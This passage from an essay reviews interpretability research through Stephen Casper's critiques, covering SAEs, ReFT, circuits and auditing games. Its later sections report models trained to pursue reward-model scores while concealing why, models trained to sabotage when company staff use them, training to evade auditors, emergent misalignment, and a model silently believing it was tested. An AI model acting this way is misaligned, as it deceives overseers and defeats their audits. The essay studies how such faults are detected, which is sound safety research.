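2. **Basic science.** They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
3. **Streetlight or toy demonstrations.** They accomplish a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or a case chosen because the method works there.
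4. **Useful engineering.** They show convincingly that an interpretability tool does a useful task better than other machine learning techniques, or does something the others can't.
5. **Net safety benefit.** They show that the tool is competitive and also does more to reduce the risks of AI than to increase them.

The dog neuron passes through the first three tiers as the evidence for it improves. A tool could be excellent engineering and still fail the fifth and last tier because of who uses it and for what, which no comparison with a baseline can settle. A tool that helps engineers understand models may also help them build more powerful ones, and Casper worries that faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. He therefore wants to judge safety work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. He expects mechanistic tools to favour defenders, because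 removing an ability from a model should generally be easier than adding one, but he has little confidence that AI companies will use the tools only for good.

### Teaching grandmasters

The work that Casper ranked highest in 2024 does not fit his own tests neatly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that corresponded to plans, and kept the ones that another AI could learn from examples and that contained something absent from human games.

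Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one of the study puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move before retreating, because the advanced pawn would later make a queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square. That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards. The four players' overall scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

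Casper considers this a reasonably unique way of doing something useful, and puts it just inside the fourth tier. But the researchers did not use the concepts to find a fault, edit AlphaZero or replace it. Of Casper's three tasks, prediction is the closest match, since a player's answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move in a position the player hadn't seen. But the aim was to make people better at chess, and the positions were not meant to be unlike those AlphaZero knew. The three tasks cover what an engineer can do with a model but not what a person can learn from one, although the engineer's criterion itself covers both.

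The evidence is also weaker than his ranking suggests. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each round, so the smallest improvement was one extra correct answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Although people had already picked up some of AlphaZero's habits by reading its games, the study had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves without the selected concepts. The study gives good evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero, but it does not establish that searching the network's internals teaches them better than going through its games, which the fourth tier requires.

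### Credit for an idea

Casper was stricter about representation finetuning, a way of adapting a language model to a new task. Potts had argued to him that it belonged in the fourth tier. The method grew out of an experiment that interpretability researchers use to find where a model stores a concept. They run the model on one input, overwrite part of its internal activity with the activity from a second input, and see whether the output changes as expected. If *h* is the original activity, *s* is the activity from the second input, and the matrix *R* picks out a few directions, the new activity is

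*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rh*).

This replaces the values of *h* in the chosen directions with those of *s* and leaves the rest alone. *ReFT* (2024) turns the experiment into a training method by changing one term:

*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *c* − *Rh*).

Training, rather than a second input, now determines the values. It finds the *R*, *W* and *c* that make the model give the right answers, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. The method trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a popular technique that learns small additions to the weights. It also beat the strongest rivals of this kind on tests of commonsense reasoning, following instructions and understanding language.

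Casper asks for this sort of comparison, but it did not persuade him, because interpretability research had mostly inspired the method rather than provided specific insights into a mechanism. He has a point, since someone can use the method without learning what any part of the model does, although the formulas are too similar for the influence to have been vague.

But his objection depends on where interpretability ends, a boundary that *EIS II* treats as unimportant. An engineer who needs to adapt a model has no reason to care where the method came from. The origin matters only to someone, such as a funder, who wants to know whether interpretability research is producing useful results and so has to decide what counts as interpretability. Casper's tiers are meant to answer the funder's question, so he needs a definition more than he did when comparing Alice with Bob.

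### The actionability checklist

A more recent standard includes both cases. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it demonstrates the action's value. Their examples of work that does well on both measures include the chess study and representation finetuning. Representation finetuning qualifies because they allow the insight to come from earlier research, and the chess study qualifies because they count teaching people as a use.

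In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a problem and an audience, propose a concrete action, try it, and evaluate it on large models and realistic data. The result should beat standard baselines such as prompting or fine-tuning, work in other settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact. They cite Casper on the harm done by weak evaluation and, like him, object to "grading on a curve", by which they mean comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

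They do define the field as work that aims to explain or analyse a model. They also define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. This is a sensible way to assign credit, but it is difficult to check. Applying it to representation finetuning would require knowing whether engineers would have thought of editing a model's activity without the earlier experiments.

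The checklist has no equivalent of Casper's fifth tier. Orgad and colleagues know that some researchers regard better performance as a dual-use problem, but they count gains in both performance and safety. A more efficient way to adapt a model for any purpose could therefore meet every item on the list, but Casper would still ask whether it had made AI safer.

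## How interpretability tools have measured up

Halfway through the 2023 sequence, Casper applied his general criticisms of interpretability tools to mechanistic interpretability as AI safety researchers practised it. He found that this work also relied on selected examples and toy tasks, and that it had produced no competitive tools that engineers could use on real problems. Experts also had to think up each explanation by hand, which he doubted would work for large models.

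One of Casper's examples was a 2017 study of an image network. The researchers generated pictures that strongly activated a neuron, then checked their interpretation against the photographs that activated it most. Casper asked why they shouldn't just use the photographs. In another group's experiment, such photographs helped people predict neurons' responses more than generated pictures did. A commenter replied that generated pictures can show which aspect of several similar photographs a neuron responds to. Casper accepted this as a reason to use both but still wanted evidence from a task.

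### One circuit and one sentence

Casper also criticised a circuit that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. It deals with sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does this in three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
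2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Casper tried a different sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob then gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the three steps remove both names and output "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly outputs "Charlie".

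One sentence is enough to show that the three steps do not fully describe how the model finds the recipient of a gift, though it can't show how well the model handles such cases in general. The steps may still be correct for the restricted set of sentences that Wang and colleagues used. When the researchers disabled the circuit, the model got worse at those sentences but kept some of its ability, so the circuit was incomplete even there. Casper nevertheless thought this study came closer than the others to a competitive use.

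He was also wary of circuits in general, because earlier work had shown that researchers can "train" a network to do a task just by deleting the weights that don't help. Finding a part of a network that performs a task may therefore reveal little about how the whole network performs that task.

Near the end of the sequence, Casper called for combined tools, tests on real systems, latent adversarial training, benchmarks for language models, and automatic translation of networks into programs. He hoped that useful tools would lead to audits of real models, and that successful ones would persuade governments to require audits.

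### Ten forecasts and a score

By 2024 much of the field's attention had moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates a model's internal activity *x* as a sum of directions,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant and almost all the strengths *f* are zero for any given input. Each direction *d* is a feature. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents from the inputs that make its strength high, and they can steer the model by changing the strength. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge.

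On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper, which appeared on 21 May and covered Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. He expected people to find the features understandable (99%), some edits using hand-picked features (95%), and a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task (80%). All three happened, and the seven outcomes he thought unlikely did not. Those seven included fixing a harmful behaviour, detecting anomalies, and making edits that were not hand-picked.

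Casper then scored the paper against his expectations. The paper gained 1 − *p* for each item it did and lost *p* for each item it didn't do, where *p* was the probability he had given that item. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven failures subtracted a total of 1.00, for a score of −0.74.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, but the score is weak evidence for this. The score is the number of successes minus the 3.74 he expected. If the ten items were independent, chance alone would typically move it by about one point in either direction. The paper also achieved all the items he had considered more likely than not and none of the others. His stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on the score, is that Anthropic had not compared its edits with other ways of changing a model.

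Casper wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did, meaning that the company might be using the work to look good in the media and to government. He complained that it promoted each paper heavily and made broad claims from selected examples. He also thought this publicity had contributed to a claim in a policy memo that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

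Several readers objected. One pointed out that the memo came from the venture capital firm a16z and that Anthropic's own researchers had said many challenges remained. Casper called this basically fair but still thought Anthropic's broad claims about SAEs contributed to such misconceptions. Another reader argued that finding out whether SAEs work on large models is important in itself, and that outsiders could not do this, though they could run some of the other missing experiments. A third asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would start with a list of edits chosen in advance and compare SAEs with existing methods for making them.

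These replies weaken the accusation about motives, for which Casper had only indirect evidence. They leave the missing baselines as a real gap.

### Eight more forecasts

In October 2024, Casper made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time every item had to be competitive with suitable baselines.

| What the paper would use SAEs to do | Probability |
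|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data | 60% |
| Find new inputs that make the model fail | 20% |
| Detect anomalies | 20% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was not represented in that data | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through a few features | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 15% |
| Attack the model through its features, or train it to resist such attacks | 10% |
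| Make the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the SAE's training data | 10% |

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to tying the forecasts to the "next paper". He said his colleagues would probably publish a good result on any one item by itself, so the outcome would depend on what a team considered enough for a paper. He recommended forecasting what would happen by a certain date instead. The scoring rule makes the problem worse, because the probabilities add up to 1.65 and a paper that did only one of the eight things perfectly would score −0.65. Casper defended the total but promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well.

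People bet on similar questions in two prediction markets. Nanda set up one on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. In October 2024 it stood at 63%, which Casper found surprisingly low. The other, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was on whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved NO on 2 June. That is unsurprising, because three items had already happened and the other five would have had to come from the seven that Casper considered unlikely. The result does not rule out one or two real successes.

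### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the kind of comparison Casper wanted. It tested SAEs on probing, which means training a small classifier to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. The usual baseline is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with a few of the feature strengths.

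Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in four conditions where they expected them to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If SAE features match real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be harder to mislead. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. But an engineer has to choose a method before seeing the test results, and when the researchers chose this way, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the final choice. SAEs also exposed misleading patterns in the datasets, but the researchers found that ordinary probes could expose them too.

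Nanda's team at Google DeepMind got a similar result in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Linear probes did very well, and SAE probes did worse. Training new SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, before changing direction more broadly that December.

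Neither test involved a planted fault. In both, the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, from which a linear probe can learn the right direction. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts that SAEs have done worse than simple baselines at both probing and steering, but argues that they can still help people discover concepts they had not thought to look for. Safety researchers similarly need to find faults that nobody has noticed, but it is hard to score a tool on this because there is no list of right answers.

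### The auditing game

Anthropic created such a list by planting a fault in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The intended aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude that these errors were real, trained it to exploit some of them, and trained it never to admit why. Claude also exploited errors that it had not practised on. The only link between these habits was Claude's belief that they would score well, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores.

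All the teams received the model, and all but one received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 habits and had to explain it and list the others. Three teams succeeded, largely by finding the few training documents that described the errors. The team without access to the data failed.

The fastest success came from an SAE. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and followed them to the incriminating documents within 90 minutes. But Anthropic's researchers later found the documents equally well by running the same sentence through a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and does not need the model's internals.

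The SAE did better in another case. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, semantic search of the training data only finds more recipes. The SAE showed features about reward-model errors among the features about cooking. Switching the reward-model features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which linked the habit to its cause. However, some auditors got the model to reveal its concern with reward models without the SAE, by writing the start of its answer for it.

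Sam Marks, who worked on the game, concluded from baselines like these that the original success was weaker evidence for SAEs than it had seemed, and that tasks where interpretability beats other methods are rarer than he had thought.

Casper was more encouraged, and called the work a proof of concept for useful interpretability in the title of his March 2025 post. For his 60% forecast to come true, researchers had to fix a harmful behaviour as well as find it. He said in the comments that he assumed they could use the features for steering, and that finding the problem was 80% of the challenge here. In practice, he expected developers to fix it with more adversarial training, an ordinary method, so they would use the SAE only for diagnosis.

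The planted fault made the diagnosis easier in at least one respect, because a handful of training documents explained what was wrong with the model, and real training data may not contain such documents. When given an empty prompt, the model also revealed information about the errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One of the researchers considered this an artefact of the training and expected the rate to be close to zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's earliest training.

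### Audits by AI agents

Four teams are too few for a reliable comparison of tools, and other researchers could not repeat the game without the model. In 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version of the model for testing auditing techniques (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). AuditBench followed in 2026 with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare the tools by how often the agent succeeds. In 2023 Casper had tried to replace the human subjects in his trojan benchmark with an AI model, which did poorly.

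The agent did best with the simpler, black-box tools. The most effective ones used other AI models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools, which use that model's internals, sometimes helped. This is the closest thing so far to the comparison that *EIS II* called for, because both kinds of tool were tested on the same task.

But the way the developers planted a behaviour strongly affected the results. The agent found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from synthetic documents rather than from demonstrations. Behaviours were harder still to find in models with better training against discovery. An average over such models depends on the mixture the developers chose, and nobody knows which kind of model most resembles one with an accidental fault.

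Another experiment shows that testing a white-box tool on planted behavior can greatly overstate how well the tool works. Researchers compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, and gave the differences to an AI agent. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as often as agents that could only prompt the model, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The researchers suspect that the differences revealed so much because the model had overfitted to the narrow data. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, most of the signal disappeared.

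Some newer tests use more realistic faults. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The models mostly did this only when Anthropic's own staff were using them, much as a real saboteur might. Anthropic then used the models in another blind auditing game, but it had not trained them to hide from auditors.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, built on earlier work about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The earlier researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features that had changed most between the original model and the misaligned one. They had chosen the bad examples, but the wider misbehaviour was a side effect, so this fault is partly natural.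 An engineer who meets a natural fault may have no healthy earlier version of the model to compare with the faulty one.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, have the best results so far. They express a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, whereas an SAE gives a list of features that somebody has to interpret. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these explanations beat the baselines. The agents could succeed without the model's training data, which had been crucial in the 2025 game.

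Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In the explanations, researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in its written answers, and they supported these findings with independent methods. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and it is the sort of discovery Casper asked for when he urged researchers to look for faults in real systems. But Anthropic presented the findings as case studies, and the comparison with baselines used the model with the planted fault.
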